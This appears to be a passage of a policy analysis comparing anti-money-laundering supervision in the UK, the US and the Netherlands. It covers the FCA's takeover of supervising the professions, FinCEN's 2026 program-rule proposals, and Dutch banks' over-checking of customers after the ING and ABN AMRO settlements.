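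There are good objections to Bello and Harvey's proposal to give up risk scores. A bank with a million customers must still decide whom to look at first, and a rough ranking is enough for that. Ferwerda and Reuter thought governments could produce such a ranking for whole sectors. Inspectors would also still need to know what to look for. "Sensible questions" is at least as open a standard as "adequate policies", so an officer who fears blame might feel less safe under it and collect even more paperwork. Bello and Harvey have a strong case against false precision, but it is harder to see how two inspectors using their alternative would reach the same verdict on the same file.

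### Twenty-three supervisors for the professions

Banks had one supervisor, but lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies and trusts had 23 between them. These were the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and 22 professional bodies. In 2018 the government created the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) to make the professional bodies' supervision more consistent and to get them to share information with each other and the police. OPBAS is part of the FCA and oversees the professional bodies, which still oversee the firms.

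HM Treasury's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025) says that OPBAS's work has improved standards. But it also cites the Treasury's 2022 review, which concluded that the remaining weaknesses in supervision might need structural reform. FATF's most recent evaluation had also found inconsistencies in supervision, particularly in the professions, and called them a significant vulnerability.

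In 2023 the Treasury consulted on four models:

- stronger powers for OPBAS, with the existing bodies left in place;
- a merger of the 22 bodies' supervisory work into a small number of them;
- one public supervisor for the professions;
- one public supervisor for every regulated firm in the country.

The consultation received 95 responses. Lawyers and accountants generally preferred a stronger OPBAS, which would let their own professional bodies keep supervising them. Financial firms, public agencies and civil society groups mostly wanted a single supervisor for the professions. On October 21, 2025, the government chose the single-supervisor model and gave the role to the FCA.

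The best argument for the change is that a supervisor with about 60,000 firms can direct its staff wherever the risk seems greatest, whereas a body that oversees only accountants cannot send its inspectors to a riskier company-formation agent. There is also some evidence that supervisors register firms inconsistently. HM Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering/Counter Terrorist-Financing (AML/CTF) Supervision Reform* (2026) describes several routes to registration, with supervisors collecting different information and applying different tests to the people behind a firm. Some firms may be able to move between supervisors and exploit the gaps. This evidence does not measure how far inspectors would disagree about the same customer file. The Treasury's claim that 23 supervisors "inevitably" produce inconsistency is a reasonable inference about inspections rather than a test result.

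The government also says that firms which already comply should not need to change their controls, since their legal duties stay the same. This is hard to reconcile with its reason for acting, which is that supervisors have interpreted the same duties differently. If they have, some firms that satisfied their old supervisor will not satisfy the new one.

Rose (2026), in *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*, reports that critics in the House of Lords also questioned the cost of moving anti-money-laundering supervision to the FCA. Lord Vaux of Harrowden called the government's impact assessment "almost laughably poor" because it assumed the rules would stay the same and ignored the burden of answering to two regulators. A solicitor, for example, would deal with the FCA on money laundering and with the existing professional body on everything else. Baroness Kramer thought OPBAS had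 been handling the fragmentation reasonably effectively, and said the FCA seemed to want the professional bodies to keep providing guidance and education without pay. The minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, replied that he did not expect materially higher costs after the move, but he knew of no separate calculation for firms with two regulators.

The Law Society of Scotland, which would lose its supervisory role, raises a more specific problem. In its example, reported in Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*, the FCA bars a firm from handling property sales while the firm still holds buyers' money. The Society can now step in and complete the sales, but it believes that neither regulator would have that power under the government's proposals.

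Moving supervision to the FCA will also put more of the rule-writing in one place. The FCA will issue and approve guidance for the professions, keep a public register of firms, and test the integrity and competence of their owners and managers. It will be able to give firms directions and appoint an outside expert to examine them. The Treasury will keep a limited power to intervene if guidance departs from the purpose of the law. Expectations should be clearer with one body writing the guidance, but that body will also decide whether firms have met them.

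The reform is not yet law. The bill had passed the Lords and was at committee stage in the Commons on November 27, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page. The government expects the FCA to take on its first firms before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030. OPBAS will continue until the transfer is complete. The FCA will then face a task that other countries have found difficult. In the latest round of FATF evaluations, no country has a top rating for supervising non-financial firms and most are only "moderate", according to RUSI's *Unfinished Business*, a commentary from a defense and security think tank. *Unfinished Business* adds that a supervisor can target risk only if it understands the firms it oversees, and that the professional bodies now hold much of that knowledge.

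### The 2026 amendments

The duties come from regulations made in 2017, which replaced those of 2007. *Dirty Cash (Money Talks)*, by the law professor Liz Campbell, examines the 2017 regulations as the British version of the EU's Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive. The Treasury amended the 2017 regulations on June 9, 2026. Most of the changes took effect on June 30, according to the *AML Regulatory Update* (2026) from the legal regulator CILEx Regulation. New checks for crypto-asset firms that deal with similar firms abroad will follow on February 1, 2027.

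In HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), the government accepts that some of the old wording had led to "inconsistent or overly cautious interpretations". This is official support for two of the critics' complaints. The memorandum followed a consultation that received 224 responses. It gives two examples, which have different causes, but no figure for how many firms had been too cautious.

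Firms had to apply enhanced checks to any transaction that was "complex or unusually large", a vague standard, since almost any company takeover is complex. HM Treasury's *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) changes the wording to "unusually complex or unusually large in each case given the nature of the transaction", so a lawyer can now compare a takeover with other takeovers.

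The other was a fixed rule. Firms had to apply enhanced checks to customers and transactions linked to countries on either of two FATF lists, one for the most serious cases and a longer one for countries under increased monitoring. Firms could not use their own judgement about a customer they knew well from a country on the longer list, so the law itself caused excessive checking. The obligation now covers only the list of the most serious cases, and firms assess the rest for themselves.

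The amendments also show that a rule granting discretion can be long. A law firm usually keeps its clients' money in one pooled account, so its bank sees the firm's name but not the clients'. The Treasury drafted a more risk-based test to make such accounts easier to get, but lawyers objected that it was too long and might leave them worse off. The final version still runs to nine paragraphs. The bank must understand what the account is for, assess the risk, consider controls and be able to justify its measures to its supervisor. After the complaints, the Treasury kept an option for simplified checks where the account holder is itself regulated, the relationship is low-risk and the clients' identities are available on request.

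Other changes are plain rules that firms can apply without interpretation, such as the change in the threshold for checks on a one-off transaction from €15,000 to £12,000. Firms will need more guidance on what "unusually complex" means. The Treasury approves one set of guidance for each sector and expects the JMLSG and its counterparts to update theirs. It will assess the amendments in a full review of the Regulations due in 2027. Meanwhile, a bank that is unsure what counts as usual can still treat every takeover as unusually complex, and inspectors are unlikely to fine it for doing so.

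## The United States: risk-based programs examined against a manual

Congress and the Treasury have added both specific and open-ended duties to the United States' rulebook since 1970, but have never replaced it all at once, the way the FSA did in 2006. Since 2005, examiners have used a published manual to help them judge banks' compliance. Banks can read in advance what examiners will look for, but they also complain that examiners' expectations have become a second set of rules.

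### Fixed duties and open ones

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the foundation of US anti-money-laundering law. A 1992 law allowed the Treasury to set minimum standards for firms' anti-money-laundering programs, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made such programs compulsory. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the program rules, lists 11 kinds of business subject to them, including banks, casinos and dealers in precious stones. Every program must have four parts: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training, and testing by someone independent of the program. The law does not fix the scale of a program, because a bank with branches in 40 countries needs a more extensive one than a credit union for teachers.

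The identification rule of 2003 specifies what information a bank must collect from customers, but not how the bank must verify it. The due diligence rule of 2016 covers customers that are legal entities, such as companies. The bank must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the entity and one person who controls it, such as the chief executive. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the bank collects each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or another permitted number, then verifies their identity.

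| Duty | Fixed in advance | Left to the bank's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Four parts, in writing | How much of each part the bank's risks call for |
| Customer identification (2003) | Four pieces of information about an individual | What evidence supports a reasonable belief that the bank knows the customer's true identity |
| Due diligence (2016) | Owners of 25 percent or more, and one controller | The customer's risk profile, the monitoring, and when to update the file |
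| Suspicious activity reports | A $5,000 threshold for suspected laundering; 30 days to file, or 60 without a suspect | Whether a transaction is suspicious |

An American bank would have to identify the tile importer's director on both grounds, but not the uncle with his 20 percent.

FinCEN sometimes assesses risk itself and writes the result into a rule. Firms ordinarily report cash transactions above $10,000. Under an order that FinCEN reissued in September 2026, money transfer and similar businesses near the southwest border must also report those between $1,000 and $10,000. According to Morrison Foerster, the new version covers particular zip codes in Texas and New Mexico instead of whole counties, and drops counties in California and Arizona altogether. The order fits Kaplow's point that a rule can respond to risk, and a shop manager still needs only a zip code to know whether it applies.

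### An examination, from planning to findings

The agencies that supervise American banks include the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) for credit unions. They coordinate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual. In the first edition, in 2005, FFIEC set three procedures as the minimum for every examination: plan the work, assess the program, and reach conclusions. OCC (2025) gave its examiners the same three as a baseline for small local banks and told them to examine more or less closely within each, depending on the bank's risk.

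FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* describes the first stage of an examination. Examiners start with the bank's own risk assessment, its latest independent test and the findings of earlier examinations. They also use the reports the bank has filed with FinCEN to identify recurring names and customers who handle a lot of cash, and to choose accounts to test. There is no quota for suspicious activity reports, and examiners should not criticize a bank solely for filing fewer than its peers. If the independent test was good, examiners can rely on it and do less of their own testing. If the bank has no adequate risk assessment, they must write one.

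Examiners must test something in every cycle, but they don't have to test every duty. The FFIEC manual gives eight examples of tests, such as sampling new accounts to confirm that the bank collected identification data, checking whether customer files record companies' owners, and comparing training records with the training policy. Seven of the eight mostly involve comparing one record with another. Only the sampling of suspicious activity alerts requires the examiner to review why the bank reported one payment and not another. Examiners can choose other tests, but one who is short of time will find the seven easier.

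Examiners then need much more judgment to reach their conclusions. Under FFIEC's *Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam*, they decide whether the bank understands its risks, whether its controls are reasonably designed to manage them, and whether its compliance officer has enough authority and resources. They also check that the board approved the program and that the minutes record the approval. For each failing, they write down how serious it is, how long it has lasted, and whether the bank had already found it.

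The agencies' response can range from a conversation with managers to a formal finding of a violation, according to FFIEC's *Appendix R*, a joint statement on enforcement. By statute, an agency must issue a cease-and-desist order, which is a binding order to fix the problem, if a bank has not established and maintained a reasonably designed program or has not corrected a problem that the agency previously reported to it. The agencies also consider a bank's record of combating money laundering when it applies to merge with another bank.

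Under the joint statement, a bank whose controls fail in one high-risk area can receive an order even if its training and independent testing are satisfactory, but a bank whose only fault is weak training ordinarily would not. If examiners criticize a bank for having no risk profiles of customers in its riskier businesses, and still find none at the next visit, the bank receives an order. Isolated or technical violations generally do not lead to one.

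The duty to punish uncorrected problems gives written findings much of their force. Suppose an examiner writes that a bank should have asked about shareholders with 20 percent stakes. The bank may doubt that the law requires this, but asking is easier than refusing and risking that the next examiner will treat the matter as more than technical.

### When guidance becomes a requirement

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained that supervision too often meant a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", with wide latitude for expectations that did not always match the law. He was promoting his own reform, so his remarks are partly advocacy. Firms, which would save money if examiners demanded less, have made similar complaints. In 2020 FinCEN received 111 comments on an early plan for reform, and some commenters argued that it is hard to set priorities while examiners'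 expectations are unclear or inconsistent. Commenters in 2024 worried that examiners would penalize a bank for spending less on low-risk customers. These comments are evidence of firms' concerns, but they don't show how often examiners overreach.

The agencies' own documents provide better evidence. FinCEN acknowledges that an explicit duty to have a risk assessment process would be new for banks. Yet many institutions already produce a formal assessment, usually every year, and some do so because regulators require or expect it. If a bank has no assessment, the examiner raises the gap with management and writes one. The joint statement lists the risk assessment among the controls whose failure can justify an order. The agencies could fairly argue that a bank needs some kind of assessment to fit its controls to its risks, but that argument does not support the single annual document that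 became common.

Bank regulators have general guidance on how banks should manage the risks of relying on mathematical models. In response to a 2021 request for comment, firms said that supervisors might expect them to apply it to their anti-money-laundering software too. FinCEN, which took no part in that guidance, shares some of their concerns and thinks the approach may be too burdensome and poorly suited to illicit finance.

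The agencies have responded mainly by restating the manual's limits. In 2019 they said in a joint statement that the extent of an examination generally depends on the bank's risk profile and the quality of its risk management (regreport.info, *'Risk-focused' approach to BSA/AML outlined in regulator/FinCEN joint statement*, 2019). They rewrote parts of the manual to emphasize this in 2020 (regreport.info, *Agencies emphasize risk-focused approach in BSA/AML exam manual updates*, 2020), and in 2021 they clarified the difference between mandatory requirements and expectations set out in guidance (ABA Banking Journal, 2021). NCUA's *Federal and State Regulators Release Updates to BSA/AML Examination Manual* adds that banks that comply and manage their risks are free to serve any type of customer. In February 2026 FFIEC removed references to reputation risk, the danger that a customer might damage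 the bank's standing, which had been one of the vaguer grounds for objecting to a lawful customer (FFIEC, 2026).

The agencies are right that only statutes and regulations bind a bank, but the complaint is about what examiners ask for in practice and what a bank feels able to refuse. Unlike the British JMLSG guidance, the American manual contains the supervisors' instructions to their own staff. It is therefore a better guide to what an examiner will do, and a bank takes a bigger risk in departing from it.

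### The 2020 Act and the first attempt to apply it

Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, programs should be risk-based, and firms should devote more of their effort to high-risk customers and activities than to low-risk ones. A bank could now cite a statute to justify lighter checks on low-risk customers such as florists, but Congress addressed the provision to the Treasury and the regulators, who must take these principles into account when they write standards for programs and examine firms. They must also consider that firms spend private money partly for the public's benefit, and that extending financial services to people who lack them is a national goal.

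The Act also required the Treasury to publish national priorities and required examiners to assess how firms use them. FinCEN issued eight priorities in June 2021, including fraud. It must update them at least every four years, but in April 2026 it was still discussing the 2021 list and acknowledged that the government's priorities might have changed.

In July 2024 FinCEN proposed a rule to carry out the Act, and the bank regulators issued their own version in August. Each firm would have had to:

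- operate a risk assessment process and base its whole program on the results;
- consider the national priorities, its own business and the reports it had already filed;
- update the assessment periodically, and at least whenever its risks changed materially;
- have its board, or an equivalent body, approve and oversee the program;
- comply within six months of the final rule.

FinCEN received 86 comments. A few supported the plan, but many objected that it would add work without making programs more effective. Firms that already assessed their risks expected another compliance formality. Some credit unions pointed out that many of their board members are volunteers, and tribal representatives feared that tribal councils would have to oversee casinos' programs.

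Commenters agreed most in opposing the draft's statement that a firm would focus its resources in a way that "takes into account" higher-risk and lower-risk customers. A bank can take low-risk florists into account and still check them as thoroughly as high-risk scrap-gold dealers, so the wording gave little protection to a bank that cut back its checks on florists. Commenters urged FinCEN to use the Act's own words, and none defended the draft's wording. FinCEN withdrew the whole proposal in April 2026.

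### What took effect in 2025 and 2026

The Treasury announced its principles for reform in June 2025. Several narrower measures have taken effect since then, and they mostly postpone or remove duties:

- In June and July 2025, the bank regulators let banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer.
- In October 2025, FinCEN and the regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, to discourage work that does not help investigators.
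- Investment advisers were due to need a program from January 1, 2026. FinCEN delayed the date to January 1, 2028.
- In February 2026, FinCEN relieved banks of the duty to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account.
- In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government.

The August decision makes the 2016 due diligence rule harder to apply. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the government's ownership database for their own checks. They must still identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer company, but for American companies they can no longer expect to check the customer's answer against the database.

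FinCEN's proposal of November 17, 2026, would amend the 2016 rule in three ways, according to WilmerHale's law firm briefing *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). It would write the February relief into the regulation. It would also add a fixed rule barring banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. Finally, it would confirm that banks may ask for more information about owners, including their immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors warrant it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

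Bessent argues that the proposal cuts unnecessary burden and gives firms more flexibility. The change to repeat checks clearly does, and WilmerHale welcomes it because collecting the same facts again annoys customers and has little value. The provision on extra information is harder to judge. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's announcement, banks could use it to reduce risk or to address "supervisory concerns". A cautious bank may conclude that it should collect information on whatever its examiner seems worried about. But WilmerHale warns that Congress, the states or a later administration could ask why a bank collected immigration data at all.

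### The proposed test for penalties

On April 10, 2026, FinCEN published the main reform, a proposed replacement for the 2024 program rule. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA issued a matching proposal, partly to spare banks from "differing standards", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve followed in July. All these rules were still proposals in late October. The consultancy BDO (2026) expects firms to have about 12 months to comply once a final rule is published.

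FinCEN kept the risk assessment requirement from 2024 but addressed several of the objections. A firm could use several assessment processes instead of a single annual one, and would no longer have to consider its past reports in them. Senior managers could approve the program instead of the board. A small bank could rely on its staff's knowledge of local businesses instead of a scoring model. FinCEN also adopted the Act's wording on resources and made it a duty for firms. Under a literal reading of that duty, a bank that spent as much effort on each florist as on each scrap-gold dealer would fall short.

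For banks, FinCEN would also separate establishing a program from implementing it. A bank would establish a program by designing the four parts properly and keeping the design up to date, and implement it by carrying it out "in all material respects". If a bank has properly established its program, only a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it could lead to an enforcement action or a significant supervisory action under the program rule. A significant supervisory action means a formal written finding that calls for significant or program-wide remedies, so an examiner's informal suggestions would not count.

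Suppose a bank's program calls for a yearly review of importers with foreign owners. If the bank misses one importer's review one year, the lapse is isolated and should not lead to a penalty. If its monitoring software misses a whole class of foreign transfers, the failure is probably material, and FinCEN gives a similar example. If the bank starts serving importers without assessing their risk, it may have failed to establish a proper program, and the higher threshold would not apply.

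The bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action and consider its views, though they could act sooner against unsafe practices. FinCEN could consider whether the bank had given investigators useful information or effectively used tools such as artificial intelligence.

FinCEN (2026) expects this flexibility to move programs away from a "check-the-box" exercise, and expects the consultation to make examiners more consistent. Like FATF, it thinks firms are best placed to judge their own risks, so examiners should not replace a bank's reasonable judgment with their own. They would instead ask whether the bank's spending follows from a reasonably designed risk assessment. FinCEN says a program that exists only on paper would fail. For example, a bank could not keep treating a new type of customer as low-risk after its own testing showed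 that type to be high-risk. But examiners would still have to start with the risk assessment, so Demetis's worry about supervisors who lack criteria for judging risk applies here too.

Lawyers disagree about how much would change. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency would bring civil cases over pervasive, systemic or egregious failures. Under the agencies' joint statement, most isolated or technical violations already don't lead to orders. But the proposal would put the threshold in a regulation and extend it to serious written findings that fall short of an order. Because an order for an uncorrected problem depends on an earlier written finding, fewer findings could also mean fewer orders.

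The notice requirement might have the opposite effect, because if FinCEN hears of every serious case in advance, it may join more of them and add its own penalties. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*, a legal analysis, counts two enforcement actions that FinCEN concluded in 2025, compared with an estimated 35 by other regulators, state officials and the Justice Department. FinCEN is still willing to impose large penalties. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. The proposed threshold would not have applied to that case, since it covers only banks.

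K2 Integrity (2026), a consultancy, thinks that much will depend on how supervisors interpret the text. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a gap in a risk assessment is a fault of design or of implementation. FinCEN lists such gaps among its examples of poor implementation, but a risk assessment is also part of the program's design. An examiner who called the gap a design fault could act without meeting the higher threshold for implementation faults, so a bank would have good reason to call it an implementation fault.

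The term "isolated" is no easier to apply. Suppose an examiner takes a random sample of 50 files from a bank with 100,000 accounts and finds one with a serious omission. The bank can call it a single mistake, but the examiner can reply that the same 2 percent rate across the whole bank would mean about 2,000 accounts. A sample that small cannot show which is right, so the examiner would have to open more files or look for a common cause.

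## The Netherlands: customer checks after large fines

Dutch prosecutors found that ABN AMRO, one of the country's three largest banks, had put about 5.5 million retail customers in its lowest risk category based only on an automated analysis of their identity data. Dutch law gave banks a lot of freedom over how to check customers, and ABN AMRO had used it to do too little. After prosecutors penalized ABN AMRO and its rival ING, Dutch banks hired many staff to check customers. By 2025 the government was saying that the effort had gone too far.

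The Dutch law, the Wwft, implements the EU's anti-money-laundering directives. It prescribes what a bank's checks must achieve and mostly leaves the method to the bank. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, supervises compliance. Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions to the financial intelligence unit, whereas most EU countries require reports only of "suspicious" ones, so Dutch reporting figures are hard to compare with those of other countries.

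### The settlements and the file reviews

ING settled first, in September 2018, for €775 million. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018), customers had used ING accounts to launder hundreds of millions of euros between 2010 and 2016. DW's *ING pays fine to settle investigation* (2018) reported that ING admitted serious shortcomings in carrying out its due diligence policies.

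ABN AMRO followed in April 2021, paying €480 million. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021) reports that the bank reviewed customers with the lowest risk rating only when some event prompted it, not periodically. One of these customers opened 192 accounts for 49 companies and used some of the accounts for tax fraud. Another, whose gambling debts the bank knew about, diverted more than €4.3 million from his employer to his own account in nine months without setting off an alert. The bank's approach was nominally risk-based, with light checks for low-risk customers, but it had skipped the analysis needed to identify those customers.

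Prosecutors also took back what ABN AMRO had saved by understaffing compliance. They estimated the staff costs of proper compliance, subtracted what the bank had spent on staff, and added the difference, €180 million, to a fine of €300 million. This gave other banks a financial reason to avoid understaffing and suggested that prosecutors would judge their efforts partly by headcount.

Banks then reviewed their existing customer files, filled the gaps and reassessed the risks, under deadlines agreed with DNB. By 2022, 28 banks were in such remediation programs, according to DNB's *From recovery to balance*. In 2021, the four largest banks spent more than €1.1 billion and employed the equivalent of more than 10,000 full-time staff on preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. A quarter of the spending went to remediation.

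Spending kept rising after that. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("Large consequences, unknown results"), a 2026 report by the national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, examined DNB's supervision of eight banks. These banks' costs rose from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7 percent after inflation, and they had about 13,000 full-time staff on this work. DNB had 19 people supervising it. The finance ministry told the auditors that much of the cost came from remediation, but by 2024 most of it was ordinary operating expense.

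### DNB's 2022 study

DNB published *From recovery to balance* in September 2022 after surveying the four largest retail banks, interviewing them and other interested parties, and telephoning 31 people who had contacted its information desk. It found that banks were taking "a rule-based approach to satisfying the open standard" because they feared that the supervisor would call them to account. For example, they questioned politicians and even politicians' children, although these customers' risk profile often did not justify it.

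Banks told DNB that they did not feel free to reduce checks when a single high-risk factor was present, even if the actual risk was negligible. Customers described being asked for tax returns, balances at other banks and information from the distant past. These customers were 31 people who had chosen to contact the regulator, so they are not a representative sample. The banks' statements are stronger evidence, although the banks had an interest in blaming the supervisor.

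The survey gave less support to the idea that banks were dropping whole groups of customers. In 2021 the four banks closed the accounts of 7,700 customers because of money laundering or terrorist financing risks, about twice as many as in 2016. That was 0.02 percent of their private customers and 0.17 percent of their business customers, spread over many sectors. The banks more often responded to these risks by restricting services, for example by limiting the use of cash, which affected nearly 45,000 customers.

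Many of the customers whose accounts the banks closed had a low or moderate risk rating, which DNB took as a possible sign of bad risk classification. But the ratings could still have been correct. Most customers are low-risk, so even a tiny closure rate among them produces many closures. DNB also counted customers who had refused to cooperate, so a customer who ignored the bank's letters could lose an account without being suspected of money laundering.

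DNB distinguished two mistakes a bank can make, checking a risky customer too little and checking a harmless one too much. Supervisors had concentrated on the first, and DNB now said they should look at both. It offered to discuss with banks a list of situations that might be low-risk:

- politicians who use low-risk products;
- foundations with a limited annual turnover;
- a private customer's simple current account;
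- consumer credit and small loans;
- private savings accounts that do not accept cash.

It also promised that not every breach would bring a fine, and acknowledged that a decision based on a careful risk assessment could later look wrong even if the bank's management had not failed. But DNB could not make that promise for the prosecutors, who have first say over whether a serious breach becomes a criminal case. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked whether banks could assume that the prosecution service agreed with DNB that banks need not fear making mistakes.

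### bunq and the freedom to choose a method

Less than six weeks after the study appeared, a court ruled on how much freedom the law gave banks. DNB had ordered bunq, an online bank, to change several parts of its customer checks, including how it determined the purpose and nature of its customer relationships. bunq favored automated screening, including the use of artificial intelligence. In its announcement of the result, bunq (2022) called DNB's strategy antiquated and ineffective.

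DNB's study had given a closely related example of banks turning an open standard into a rule. When banks accept a new customer, they draw up an individual profile of expected transactions from what the customer tells them. Many banks would rather place the customer in a group of similar people and look for departures from that group's pattern.

On October 18, 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled partly for bunq and partly for DNB. bunq won on the question of purpose and nature because the tribunal held that DNB had not proved that bunq's screening method broke the law, according to Vixio's trade press report *’A Historic Day’* (2022). DNB won on several other points. Its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists bunq's failures to investigate the source of customers' funds, identify beneficial owners, and apply the rules on enhanced checks for politically exposed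 persons. bunq therefore still had to comply with the other two parts of DNB's instruction, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's note *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*.

The ruling gives some protection to a bank with an unusual method. A supervisor who objects has to show that the method fails to meet the law's requirements, not just that other banks do things differently. Bunq won this point because DNB lacked proof, so the ruling does not show that bunq's software caught more launderers than a questionnaire would have. The bank was free to choose its method, but it still had to find out who owned a company.

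A later case shows why a bank might hesitate to use that freedom. In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for breaches between January 2021 and May 2022. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Bunq fined €2.6m in the Netherlands for monitoring breaches*, DNB based the fine on four customer files. bunq objected within days, and DNB ruled on the objection in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025). A bank that can be fined over four of its many files has a strong reason to make every file, including the florist's, look complete.

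### The banking association's standards

The ruling allowed banks to choose a method but did not specify when they had done enough. Auditors at the Algemene Rekenkamer found that banks had asked DNB about the open standards during its examinations and had not always received an answer. The Dutch Banking Association has since filled some of these gaps with its Industry Baselines, to which DNB contributed. These standards set out how banks can meet the law's open duties in proportion to the risk. One from 2023 covers politically exposed persons.

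DNB's *Proportionality in perspective* (2026) reports on a survey of five banks that covered the effects of this standard. Banks that had adopted it distinguished more carefully between politicians and rated a smaller share of them high-risk. Some of the other banks still rated all politicians high-risk by default. DNB also says that if an existing customer counts as politically exposed only because of a relative, and nothing suggests that the customer's circumstances have changed or that the risk is higher, the bank can record this and ask nothing more. These results are encouraging, but the banks that adopted the standard may already have been inclined to check less, and DNB did not publish figures for the difference.

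The baselines bring back something like rules. An employee can look up the type of customer and the risk factors to find out what to do, much as in Kaplow's example of a legislature that prescribes different checks for different classes of company. The Dutch Banking Association wrote in *Undesirable consequences of de-risking for customers and banks* that it wanted "controlled and predictable processes" for assessing risk, and predictability is the usual argument for rules.

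The baselines give Dutch banks something to show an inspector when they have asked a customer for fewer documents or details, which they previously lacked. The older kind of checklist set a minimum, and a nervous bank could always ask for more than it listed. As with the British JMLSG guidance, banks can depart from the baselines, and the industry helped decide how many checks are necessary. Because the industry also pays for the checks, it has an incentive to set the level too low, which is a good reason for DNB to be involved.

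But the baselines could become requirements, as American banks say their examiners' expectations have. The auditors warned that when DNB illustrates an open standard with examples, banks may read the examples as obligations, even if they don't fit the banks' own risks.

### What customers experienced

The Algemene Rekenkamer asked three groups about their dealings with banks. It expected all three to feel the effects of the checks, but their answers differed widely.

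| Group | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, bars and hotels | 149 owners | 70 percent reported no checks; most of the rest had only answered questions |
| Former politicians and senior judges | 75 people | About 90 percent reported checks; 60 percent said that relatives had been checked too |
| Religious institutions | Interviews with umbrella organizations | All reported checks; mosques and migrant churches reported more frequent and more intrusive ones |

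Hospitality is a cash-heavy trade with a recognized laundering risk, yet its owners reported the least trouble, and banks often accepted a short explanation by telephone. The law requires extra checks on politicians and their families, which explains some of the difference in treatment, but it does not require more checks on mosques than on Protestant churches. Mosques said that banks questioned both domestic and foreign payments, including some unrelated to cash collections. The auditors saw this as a sign of discrimination.

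The auditors also found a disparity in the banks' reports to the financial intelligence unit. Of 217 reports about suspected money laundering in 2023, 61.8 percent concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name, far more than the share of people with a migration background in the population would suggest. Sanctions and lists of high-risk countries probably explain part of this. The auditors did not examine the banks and could not tell what criteria they had used, so the figure cannot establish discrimination. But nobody gave the auditors a risk-based explanation that accounted for the whole gap.

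In an earlier inquiry, DNB found that banks' discrimination policies dealt mainly with employees and contained little about the treatment of customers. In a follow-up, DNB (2025) reported that banks had since taken important steps.

New customers also had trouble opening accounts. In 2024, about a quarter of account applications at the banks the auditors studied were refused or never completed. That includes applications refused for reasons unrelated to money laundering and those dropped by people who changed their minds.

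The government has accepted much of the criticism. Its May 2025 policy mainly aims to reduce the burden on honest citizens and businesses and to raise barriers for criminals, according to ministers' written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026). The auditors were unimpressed because ministers had already promised more risk-based checks in 2019 and 2022. Banks also want to save money. DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026) reports that about one in five bank employees works on these checks, and that in October 2025 the big banks expected to cut around 2,600 such jobs within two years as artificial intelligence took over routine work. This will help customers only if the banks also send fewer questions, since customers still have to answer them and automation makes it cheaper to question everyone.

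### Did the fines cause the over-checking?

Some of the extra checking was overdue. ABN AMRO could hardly have fixed its treatment of 5.5 million customers without contacting many harmless ones. The failures also continued after the settlements. DNB's *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft de Volksbank N.V*, a decision to fine another bank, records that in May 2022, after the agreed deadlines had passed, the bank's own compliance department judged its repairs inadequate or unfinished.

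The reporting figures are also consistent with catching up, at least until 2021. The first two columns of numbers below come from DNB's study, and the last is their ratio.

| Year | Unusual transactions reported by banks | Bank transactions declared suspicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22,789 | 4,163 | 18% |
| 2018 | 67,524 | 15,437 | 23% |
| 2019 | 147,952 | 12,919 | 9% |
| 2020 | 245,143 | 40,382 | 16% |
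| 2021 | 262,991 | 47,325 | 18% |

If banks had only been protecting themselves, the additional reports should have been worse than the old ones and the ratio should have fallen. It dipped in 2019 but was back at its old level by 2021, when there were more than eleven times as many reports. This is only a rough test, because the intelligence unit may declare a transaction suspicious in a later year than the bank reported it, and the unit's staffing and priorities affect the total. Banks' reports then doubled to more than 530,000 in 2024, but there is no comparable ratio for that year.

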